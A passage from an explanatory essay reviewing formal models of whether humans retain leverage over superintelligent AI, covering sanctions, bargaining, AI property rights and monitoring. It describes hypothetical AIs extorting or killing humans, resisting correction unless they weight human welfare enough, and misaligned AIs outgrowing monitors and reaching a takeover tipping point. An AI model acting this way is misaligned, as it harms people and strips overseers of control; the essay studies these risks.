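He chose that path to illustrate the argument, but he also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values spread over wide ranges. When humans had no way to sanction the AI, a deal that was good for both sides existed in 62% of the combinations, but humans got such a deal from an uncaring AI in only 37%. They got such a deal in 99.6% of cases when independence, λ and the AI's bargaining power were all low, and in 4% when all three were high. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni picked, so they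 aren't forecasts, but they do show that an AI's need for people overstates how well people will do.

### The same AI with and without a sanction

To compare the worlds with and without sanctions, suppose the AI is fully independent (θ = 1) and gives human welfare no weight. We set s = 4, so humans need a quarter of the resources to get back to 0.632. We also set λ = 0.5 and give the two sides equal bargaining power. In the world with sanctions, humans can destroy 5 units of the AI's output.

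| | γ | Human share of resources | Human payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction, AI capability 10 | 0.5 | 26% | 0.650 |
| Sanction, AI capability 50 | 0.1 | 9.7% | 0.323 |
| No sanction, any capability | 0 | No deal | 0.316 |

At a capability of 10, the AI gives up about a quarter of the resources to avoid losing half its output, and humans end up slightly better off than before it existed. Without the sanction, they would get half their baseline. At a capability of 50, the AI would lose only 5 units out of 50 from the same sanction, so it offers humans just enough to make conflict pointless, and they gain only 0.007 from being able to punish it.

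Losing the power to punish therefore hurts humans most when the AI is only moderately capable. When the AI is very strong, that power has already lost most of its value to humans, even though they can still do as much damage as before.

Under Proposition 1, a deal above the baseline is possible as long as γ is more than 0.25, which here means an AI capability below 20. With equal bargaining power, humans stay above the baseline only up to a capability of about 10.8. If the AI had 85% of the bargaining power, even the sanction against an AI with a capability of 10 would leave humans with only 0.45.

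The model exaggerates how quickly the sanction fades because it gives the AI all the resources if bargaining fails, even though humans keep half their welfare and must need some resources to live on. At s = 4, a payoff of 0.316 requires 9.5% of resources. If the AI lacks that 9.5% during a conflict, humans with the sanction get about 0.69 at a capability of 10 and 0.43 at a capability of 50. Their payoff still falls towards 0.316 as capability rises, but more slowly.

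The size of the loss also depends heavily on λ, for which nobody has a good estimate. The next table varies λ and keeps everything else in the original example the same.

| Share of baseline lost if bargaining fails (λ) | Sanction, capability 10 | Sanction, capability 50 | No sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.764 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 0.25 | 0.705 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 0.5 | 0.650 | 0.323 | 0.316 |
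| 1 | 0.547 | 0.173 | 0 |

Without sanctions, and with an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them, people get only what a failed bargain leaves them. If it leaves them everything they had before, then losing the sanction means they lose only the improvement they could have extracted. If it leaves them nothing, the sanction was all that kept them alive. Even a weak sanction is worth having in that case. At a capability of 50, it raises their payoff from 0 to 0.173.

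Theorem 4 supports the direction of these results beyond the example. Mohseni proves that when the two sides reach an agreement, the human share never rises as the AI becomes more independent, as humans stand to lose more from conflict, or as the AI gains bargaining power. The proof assumes γ is zero but applies whatever the AI's goals are.

### How much the AI would have to care

If humans have no leverage left, only an AI that values their welfare will keep them above the baseline. Mohseni gives the AI a payoff of

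u_A = (1 − α) × (its own output) + α × (the human payoff),

where α is the weight on human welfare. Leaving humans the share they need costs a fully independent AI κx_h in output and gains it b_H in human welfare, where b_H is the baseline of 0.632. The gain outweighs the loss only if αb_H is greater than (1 − α)κx_h. Proposition 3 turns this into a minimum weight:

α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + b_H).

This minimum holds however the two sides bargain, because it follows directly from what the AI gives up and what it values. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, the required weight rises to κ / (κ + u′), where u′ is the rate at which the human payoff rises at the needed share. When s is 4, u′ is about 1.47.

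| AI capability | Minimum weight under any bargain | Weight needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

An AI that gives human welfare a weight of 0.95 can still have more at stake in its own goal. The human payoff can never exceed 1, while an AI with a capability of 50 can produce 50 units of its own goal. Weighted by 0.05, those units are worth 2.5 to the AI, while human welfare is worth at most 0.95. Mohseni warns that particular values of α mean nothing apart from the units, and he relies only on the trend as α approaches 1.

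An AI's care for humans counts for less if training teaches it to value a measurable stand-in for their welfare, such as people's approval ratings. If only half of the stand-in's value tracks real welfare and the rest is fixed, an AI that gives the stand-in a weight of 0.95 bargains like one that gives human welfare a weight of about 0.90, which would be too little at a capability of 50.

### Whether an AI would bother to take anything

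The strongest reason to expect a small λ is that the AI might have no use for what people own. Barnett makes a version of this argument in a discussion below his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). As people become less important to the economy, he says, AIs will find it easier to harm them but will also gain less by doing so. He compares people to today's hunter-gatherers, whom nobody has much reason to attack because they have little power and almost never stand in the way of anyone else's plans.

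The comparison covers only one motive for harming people, removing an obstacle. An AI that wants land will want it whether or not the residents are a threat, and settlers in North America took land from tribes because they wanted it. Barnett considers a harsher comparison, with the wild animals that people kill by clearing forests. He thinks humans would fare better than animals because they can negotiate and trade, and may enhance their abilities to keep up with AI. But being able to negotiate helps only if one has something to offer or threaten, and humans can already negotiate in the example above.

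Barnett also claims that even AIs that extorted people wouldn't leave them worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would make the economy much larger, and that people could still retire comfortably. He acknowledges that he hasn't fully defended this view. In the worked example, however, humans lose almost half their welfare even though an AI with a capability of 50 makes the economy far larger and human productivity four times higher.

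Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises the extortion problem in the same discussion. If AIs don't care about people, they could agree among themselves to threaten everyone and take what they wanted. Both sides would prefer a settlement to a war, but the terms would get worse for people as war became less risky for the AIs and people had less to offer. Eventually, the AIs would offer only a painless death in return for not resisting. In Mohseni's terms, this is the bottom row of the table, with γ shrinking to zero. Byrnes's argument shows that a shared preference for a deal over war doesn't protect people by itself, though the argument also assumes that the AIs want what humans have.

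Mohseni accepts that if the AI can get everything it wants without touching human resources, λ is zero and humans keep their baseline. He argues only that this is unlikely for an AI whose uses for resources never run out. Such an AI could make λ positive without starting a war, by outbidding people for land and energy, as in the energy shortage that Noah Smith worries about.

He also agrees with Barnett that people who care only about consumption may need few resources to be satisfied. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and the AI has a reason to resist that even if its goals are modest. Suppose people put half the weight of their welfare on control, and no amount of consumption would make up for losing all of it. If the AI has all the bargaining power and expects to lose 80% of its goal to correction, it will accept correction only if it gives human welfare a weight of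 at least 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. If it expects to lose only 10%, a weight of about 0.17 is enough. Better oversight therefore requires an AI that gives more weight to human welfare, or the AI won't accept it.

Thompson considers an AI that doesn't want human resources but harms people as a side effect, for instance through pollution. Following the economist Ronald Coase, he suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. Suppose an AI's cooling water ruins fisheries worth 50 and a cleaner system would cost it 10. A deal would help both sides only if people have something the AI values at more than 10 and can't take or make for itself. Greater harm doesn't give people more to offer, and because Thompson's AI is self-sufficient, they may have nothing of that kind.

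### Goals that can be satisfied

The required weight approaches 1 only because Mohseni assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable. When he reran his 16,384 cases with goals whose value doesn't grow with the AI's capability, the required weight never reached 0.9, whereas it did in 42% of cases under the original assumption. But the AI still had to give human welfare some weight in 63% of cases, exactly as many as before. Goals that can be satisfied reduce how much the AI needs to care about humans, but they don't replace the leverage humans have lost.

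Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that an AI's goals would all be satiable. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates Yudkowsky's point that one open-ended preference is enough to keep an AI wanting more resources. A person who wants oxygen and a better world can get enough oxygen, but can always use more resources to improve the world.

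Yudkowsky adds that even an AI content with "good enough" might build something more ambitious, just as a lazy person might create tireless servants because that takes the least effort. The servants might then take far more than their creator needed.

The oxygen argument shows that the AI could always use more resources, but not how much it would value them. Suppose an AI got nearly all it wanted from a single power plant and only weakly wanted more. It would still prefer the whole Sun to most of it, but even a weak concern for people could outweigh that preference, because the two would be similarly weak. This is why Mohseni's condition compares the value of extra resources to the AI with their value to humans.

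Developers may also benefit from satisfying some of an AI's easily satisfied wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares these wants to hunger, which evolution made powerful but people can now satisfy easily. If an AI can satisfy such a want only by getting around its developers, giving it what it wants removes that reason to get around them. This helps while developers still control the AI, but it helps less with a superintelligence that has one open-ended want among its many satisfied ones.

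### Why a tiny cost might still be too much

Keeping people alive might take a negligible share of a superintelligence's resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Mohseni accepts that growth makes it easier to keep people alive but says it gives an uncaring AI no reason to do so. When θ is 1 and γ is 0, the AI loses at least a little on every unit of resources it leaves to people.

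Yudkowsky makes the same point by comparing Earth's sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and would have to leave a gap to keep Earth alive. Even if Arnault gave away his whole fortune at random in $77 gifts, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them. There are far more than 2.2 billion possible uses for $77, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

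Selling the AI something wouldn't necessarily help. Even if Arnault would pay $77 for a cookie, a stranger could sell him one at that price only if nobody else sold cookies for less.

Leaving the gap would also take some engineering. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of the book's supplement, points out that the gap would have to follow Earth around its orbit and that the AI would have to aim the collectors' waste heat away from the planet. The AI would probably start its expansion on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers, and sparing the oceans would slow it down.

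These arguments are convincing if the AI has exactly zero concern for people. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that is the wrong case to focus on. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. With so little to gain, even a very slight preference about whether people live would determine what the AI does. He notes that humanity would happily spend more than a trillionth of its resources (about $100 a year) on all kinds of minor concerns. Soares replied that his essay dealt only with total indifference, and that getting an AI to care even a little in the right way is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

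In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, keeping people alive would delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to do so, out of concern for people or because somebody else would reward them. He expects about half of all people to die after such a takeover, with a 25% chance that everyone does. One commenter on the post put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 15%. Both the 85% and the 15% are personal judgements that no experiment has tested on anything like a superintelligence. Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky that AIs with all the power and neither motive would let everyone die.

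Christiano's tiny preference and Mohseni's near-total care are both consistent with the formula in Proposition 3, but for different values of κx_h, the output the AI gives up by leaving humans what they need. If people need a billionth of all resources and the AI's capability is 1,000, κx_h is one millionth, and a weight of about 0.0000016 is enough. If its capability is a trillion, κx_h is 1,000 and the minimum weight is over 0.999. Slight care therefore remains enough only if the share of resources people need shrinks about as fast as the AI's capability grows. In Mohseni's model, if human productivity rises in step with the AI's capability, the required weight levels off, at about 0.73 when the two are equal. Mohseni doubts that human productivity can keep up, because technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs only to a point.

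The two sides also have different outcomes in mind. Greenblatt points out that an AI with a slight concern for people might boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter. People would survive, as his and Christiano's arguments require, but their welfare would be far below its pre-AI baseline.

Slight care also protects people less well if the AI is impatient. An AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.5 loses almost 6% of its plans' value by delaying them a month, which is far more than a billionth. Competition could have the same effect on a patient AI, because a delay of a few days hardly changes how much the AIs can eventually collect between them but could decide which of them gets it. Christiano thinks such a conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, ahead of an AI that doesn't care about people at all.

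## Whether other AIs or the law could punish on humans' behalf

Most people couldn't stop a determined burglar themselves, but they can call the police. Humans too weak to punish a superintelligence might similarly rely on others to do it. AIs might have their own reasons to obey courts that protect human property, or AIs that care about humans might restrain those that don't. Either arrangement would restore some of the cost of conflict, γ, that humans could no longer impose themselves. But the enforcer would have to be able to restrain a superintelligence, and willing to do so for people who may have nothing to offer in return.

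### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AIs should have the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as corporations already do. These rights are meant to protect humans, and the argument for them doesn't depend on whether AIs have feelings.

Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. A developer gains by replacing an AI that only partly shares its goals, and the government would back the developer if the AI resisted. A misaligned AI therefore expects humans to shut it down or retrain it. Threatening it with further penalties does not deter it more, because it already expects the worst. The table gives Salib and Goldstein's example payoffs when each side can either attack (try to disable the other permanently) or leave the other alone.

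| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| The AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If they don't, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back.

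A law against deleting AIs would be a fragile remedy. Suppose humans could still make an AI work for them, but the law shifted 1,500 of their gains to it, leaving them with 3,500. The AI would obey, because fighting back would bring it only 1,000. But if a one-sided attack had originally been worth 3,999 to humans, they would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, leaving them with at most 2,999. They would do better by leaving the AI alone for 3,000, and the AI would respond by attacking them. Humans would also be tempted to repeal a law that only cost them money.

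Contracts are more stable because both sides gain from them. Suppose an AI agrees to design a vaccine in return for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both keep the bargain, but a side that takes what it was promised and gives nothing back gets 5. Without a court, both would cheat, so they don't trade. If a court makes a side that cheats pay damages, cheating an honest partner brings only 2, so both keep the bargain.

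No court could enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue. But courts can enforce small contracts, and their gains add up. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than either could get from a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is true only if the parties are patient enough. An endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth 3 / (1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor between one trade and the next. This total exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI with a yearly δ of 0.9 would have to make at least 176 such trades a year. That number seems easy to reach in a large economy, but if the AI gained only 0.03 from each trade, it would need more than 17,500 a year.

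Even when trade is worth more than war, each side may attack because it expects the other to. Let V be the value of all future trade to the AI, and t the chance it gives to humans choosing peace. It trades if

Vt > 5,000t + 1,000(1 − t), or t > 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

The AI has to be 91% sure that humans will cooperate if V is 5,100, but only 17% sure if V is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein think humans could increase this trust by granting rights early, to AIs so weak that humans could take everything they produce. Giving up that income would show that humans meant to cooperate.

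They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging for parties that can hurt or profit from each other, but they don't show how a party that could do neither would fare.

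#### Fines that an AI would pay itself

Giving AIs rights could also fix a weakness in today's sanctions, which mostly fall on the company that runs an AI. An AI with its own money could pay its own fines. A court could bar it from certain kinds of business, as courts can take away a dishonest lawyer's licence.

Salib and Goldstein would use such penalties to stop AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, or from buying weapons and political influence. They would base each penalty on how much the offence helped the AI escape control. If an AI secretly spent $1,000 on making itself more capable, it might not have harmed anybody yet, in which case ordinary damages would be zero.

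The same rights would let an AI accumulate wealth, which it could use to become too strong to punish. Salib and Goldstein accept this risk because, in their model, an AI without rights attacks almost at once. They would deny AIs any right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve themselves. But if humans could control an AI safely for another ten years without giving it rights, letting it own property might make it dangerous sooner.

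### AIs that need nothing from humans

Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AIs of moderate power, excluding those that could reliably overpower humanity, need nothing from it and risk nothing by attacking. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first candidates for rights are that strong.

They don't assume that every superintelligence would be in this group. Like Noah Smith, they think a superintelligence short of computer chips could still gain by hiring people, but one short of energy would gain more by seizing the power stations and letting people starve. They hope a very capable AI would solve its energy shortage, for instance by developing fusion power, and then be limited by chips again.

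Humans could also make an attack less profitable. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would automatically cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI overthrew humanity. People could manage without these chips more easily than an AI could. Suppose the system worked half the time and cut the value of a successful attack from 5,000 to 1,000. An attack would then be worth 3,000 on average, and just over 1,000 trades would make peace more attractive. The system would punish the AI even if no humans were left to order it. But a superintelligence might disable the system or stockpile chips beforehand, and a false alarm could destroy the AI chip industry.

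Mohseni objects that rights to trade restrain an AI only while it gains more from trade than from breaking the rules, and that this will stop being true once the AI no longer needs humans. Even if a court can make the AI pay for breaking a contract, it can't make the AI want a new one. Once the AI no longer values trade, the law protects people only if someone can still enforce it against the AI.

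### One law for humans and AIs

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that humans could live well under laws that AIs also needed themselves. He compares the human future to retiring abroad, since retirees have few skills to sell and mainly need a country that respects their property. If robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans, people could live comfortably on income from their property, even if the robots had very different values.

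This would protect people in proportion to their property. Someone who lives on wages and owns nothing would have no retirement income for the law to protect. People whose incomes rose more slowly than food and energy prices could also fall below the pre-AI baseline without anyone breaking the law.

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* (2026) explains why AIs might keep a law protecting human property even after human work had lost all its value. If AIs seized human property, each would have to worry that the others might take its own property next. Owners would also invest less, leaving less for anybody to buy. Assadi gives the example of Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could change the constitution to seize it, and they would easily win a civil war. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards.

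This fear could protect humans. Suppose there are 100 AIs, each with property worth 100, and humans own 500 in total. Each AI would gain 5 from an equal share of the humans' property. If the seizure raised an AI's chance of losing everything by r, it would lose 100r on average, so it would oppose the seizure if r were above 5%. If humans owned only 10, each AI would gain 0.1 and would oppose the seizure if r were above 0.1%. Humans could therefore become safer as their share of the world's wealth shrank, provided that AIs still regarded theft from humans as a threat to themselves.

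The AIs would also have to stop a single thief. Like the humans in Thompson's game, they would compare what they would lose by punishing the theft with what they would lose by ignoring it. If each AI lost 3 by punishing the thief, it would do so only if ignoring the theft raised its own risk of losing everything by more than 3%. Each would also prefer that the others punish the thief, just as country B preferred not to punish an AI that had robbed only country A.

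Assadi supports the argument with Soviet history. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, seized peasants' crops and tried to abolish private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin soon retreated from these policies. The civil war makes it hard to say how much of the damage came from the attack on property. The Bolsheviks also threatened almost every property owner in the country, whereas AIs might threaten only human owners.

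### Where AIs might draw the line

AIs could agree to protect one another's property and take everything humans own. In the example, r would then be close to zero, because no AI would expect to be reclassified as a human. Assadi recognizes this possibility and two others: a single dominant AI would have no other AIs to reassure, and AIs that were very good at acting together might protect only those with the same ability.

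He doubts that AIs would choose to side with each other against humans. Many other divisions are possible, including alliances of some humans and AIs against others, and most divisions never lead to war. He thinks enslaving AIs would make a split between AIs and humans more likely. In Haiti, for example, after the revolution by enslaved people, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of all the French in 1804. Giving AIs rights might stop them from seeing humans as a common enemy.

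*Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, another of Hanson's essays, adds that targeting a group that is well integrated into society is risky. Its members would hear about the plan early, retaliate against the people behind it and suggest other victims. Destroying the group would also disrupt its dealings with everyone else. These protections help a group that can still fight back or that others need. Humans without leverage would be protected only by AIs' fear that they might be next.

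Assadi also points out that a man selling ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon, although Amazon is far better organized. But a government stronger than Amazon protects them both. Humans would need a similar government stronger than the AIs, and it may not be willing to protect them.

The clearest historical warning is that conquerors have often kept property rights secure among themselves. Settlers who took land from American tribes had little reason to fear that the government would take their own farms next. Assadi replies that expelling the Cherokee hurt the United States, because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers and the wars grew worse. But that harm came from people outside the settlers' system of property rights who could still fight. He accepts that British colonists in Tasmania may have gained by taking everything, since the Tasmanians were much weaker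 and had no authorities who could negotiate.

AIs might not need to exclude humans openly. For example, they could impose a very high tax on land used to grow food. The law would apply equally to everyone, but only humans would have to pay the tax, and AIs would have little reason to fear that it would lead to the seizure of their own property.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers a group in which the majority crushes anyone who tries to dominate the weak. This protects the weak as long as most of the group, weighted by power, remains committed to the law. Today, majorities seldom vote to take everything a minority owns. This restraint might survive among AIs if it comes from the way institutions work, but it might not if it comes from human traits such as empathy or conformism. Assadi accepts that other Americans leave Alaska alone partly because they care about Alaskans, and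 nobody knows how well the arrangement would work without that concern.

Assadi thinks the danger is greatest if a powerful society of AIs appears suddenly. Gradual development would give AIs time to build their lives around existing property law. He personally puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10%, partly because the supply of chips could not grow fast enough to support it. Even slow development would only delay the choice of where to draw the line.

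### When misaligned AIs grow faster

Humans might do better with enforcers that care about them. Mohseni's Proposition 7 asks whether such AIs could keep control of a population that also contained misaligned ones. The population consists of variants, which grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves humans a share x_a, while a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. An aligned variant therefore keeps 1 − x_a, and a misaligned one keeps 1 − σq on average. Misaligned variants spread if

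σq < x_a.

Suppose aligned AIs leave humans 25% of the resources, and monitors catch 60% of misaligned AIs and take half of what each one has. The expected sanction is 30%, which is more than the 25% aligned AIs give up, so misaligned AIs gradually disappear. If monitors caught only 45%, the expected sanction would be 22.5%, and misaligned AIs would spread.

The sanction makes misaligned AIs grow more slowly, so unlike deterrence, it doesn't require them to understand it or change their behaviour.

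If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, misaligned AIs weaken enforcement as they spread. Mohseni assumes that only the aligned ones report offenders, so detection falls to q₀(1 − z) when a share z of the population is misaligned. Here q₀ is the detection rate when almost every AI is aligned. The two kinds grow equally fast at

z = 1 − x_a / (σq₀) = 1 − 0.25/0.3,

or about 17%.

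| Misaligned share of AIs | Detection rate | Misaligned AIs keep | Aligned AIs keep | Misaligned share then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 0.73 | 0.75 | Falls |
| 20% | 48% | 0.76 | 0.75 | Rises |
| 50% | 30% | 0.85 | 0.75 | Rises faster than at 20% |

Misaligned AIs die out if they start as less than 17% of all AIs. Above that share, each increase in their numbers makes them harder to catch, until they take over completely. A flawed update that made a fifth of all AIs misaligned at once would therefore be enough to start a takeover.

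Harsher penalties make the population safer. If monitors took everything a misaligned AI had, the tipping point would rise to about 58%. The tipping point falls when aligned AIs give more to humans, because they then grow more slowly. If they left humans 30% instead of 25%, it would fall to zero.

The model also assumes that AIs use no resources to monitor one another. If monitoring used up 5% of an aligned AI's resources, aligned and misaligned AIs would both keep 0.7, and aligned AIs would lose their advantage. Aligned AIs that skipped monitoring would then outgrow those that did it.

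Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. If humans did the monitoring, misaligned AIs could not weaken it just by becoming more numerous, but humans would probably catch fewer offenders as AIs became more capable. In his simulation, aligned AIs do the monitoring, and detection still falls as capability grows. The population begins with 80% of AIs giving human welfare a weight of at least 0.99. Average human welfare falls below the pre-AI baseline after capability grows about 180-fold if the mix of AIs never changes, and after it grows about sevenfold with fast selection. These figures depend on the values Mohseni chose, including how quickly detection gets worse.

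A single caring AI would not solve the problem. In Proposition 13, several AIs can each give resources to humans, and every AI that cares about humans benefits from the others' gifts. An AI therefore gives nothing until every AI that cares more has given all it has. Suppose two AIs each control half of the output, and the one that cares more gives humans 30% of the total. It keeps 20% while the other keeps 50%, so the other grows two and a half times as fast in absolute terms. The human share eventually falls to or below what people need to reach their baseline, unless every AI with resources cares enough. With a capability of 50 and the values used earlier, each AI would have to weight human welfare at more than 0.97.

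### Why the enforcer has to care

Mohseni uses these problems to argue against expecting institutions to replace alignment. If a law still binds a superintelligence after humans have lost their leverage, either another AI is enforcing it or the superintelligence has a built-in constraint. In the first case, people depend on how much the enforcer cares about them, so in Mohseni's view the law only moves the alignment problem to the enforcer. The second case is itself a form of alignment.

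Hanson and Assadi describe a possible exception, an AI that protects human property only to keep its own property safe. The AI wouldn't need to care about human welfare, so their argument is more than a restatement of alignment. But it would need to believe that a world in which AIs robbed humans was dangerous to itself, and humans would be safe only as long as it found no reliable way to exclude them from the law's protection.

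Paying another AI to restrain a superintelligence wouldn't ensure that it did so. The clans of Genoa could safely hire an outsider to keep order because he was too weak to dominate them. But an AI strong enough to restrain a superintelligence could take the payment without doing the work.

Assadi suggests that giving AIs property rights might encourage developers to build AIs that care about others. If AIs kept their own wages, a company could recover the cost of training an AI only if the AI chose to pay it back. Companies would therefore have a commercial reason to solve alignment. But an AI trained to send money to its developer would not necessarily protect anybody else.

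### Agreeing on terms while humans still have leverage

Humans can bargain for better protection before they need it. In the earlier example, their share of resources fell from 26% to 9.7% as the AI's capability rose from 10 to 50. If the AI could bind itself at the earlier stage to leave them 26% permanently, their payoff would no longer fall by half. The AI could also gain, because its own output would rise from 7.4 units to 37 if humans let it keep developing. If humans waited until the AI no longer feared a halt, it would have no reason to offer these terms.

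The agreement would still need something to enforce it later. Assadi discusses a "treaty bot", an AI that the parties design together to make everyone keep an agreement. One party might hide a flaw in it that a less capable party couldn't find. Humans would be the less capable party in an agreement with a superintelligence, so they would have a better chance of checking the treaty bot if they built it while the AIs helping them were still weak enough to supervise. The treaty bot would also have to stay loyal to the agreement and keep up with other AIs as they grew stronger.

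Legal rights raise the same timing problem. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have rights before they pose a serious threat, and doubt that those rights would stop humans from acting against AIs that later proved dangerous. But granting rights early would give AIs more time to gather wealth and allies. Humans would therefore need working ways to detect offences and collect penalties from the start, since an AI too powerful for the courts to punish would have little reason to let humans add them later.
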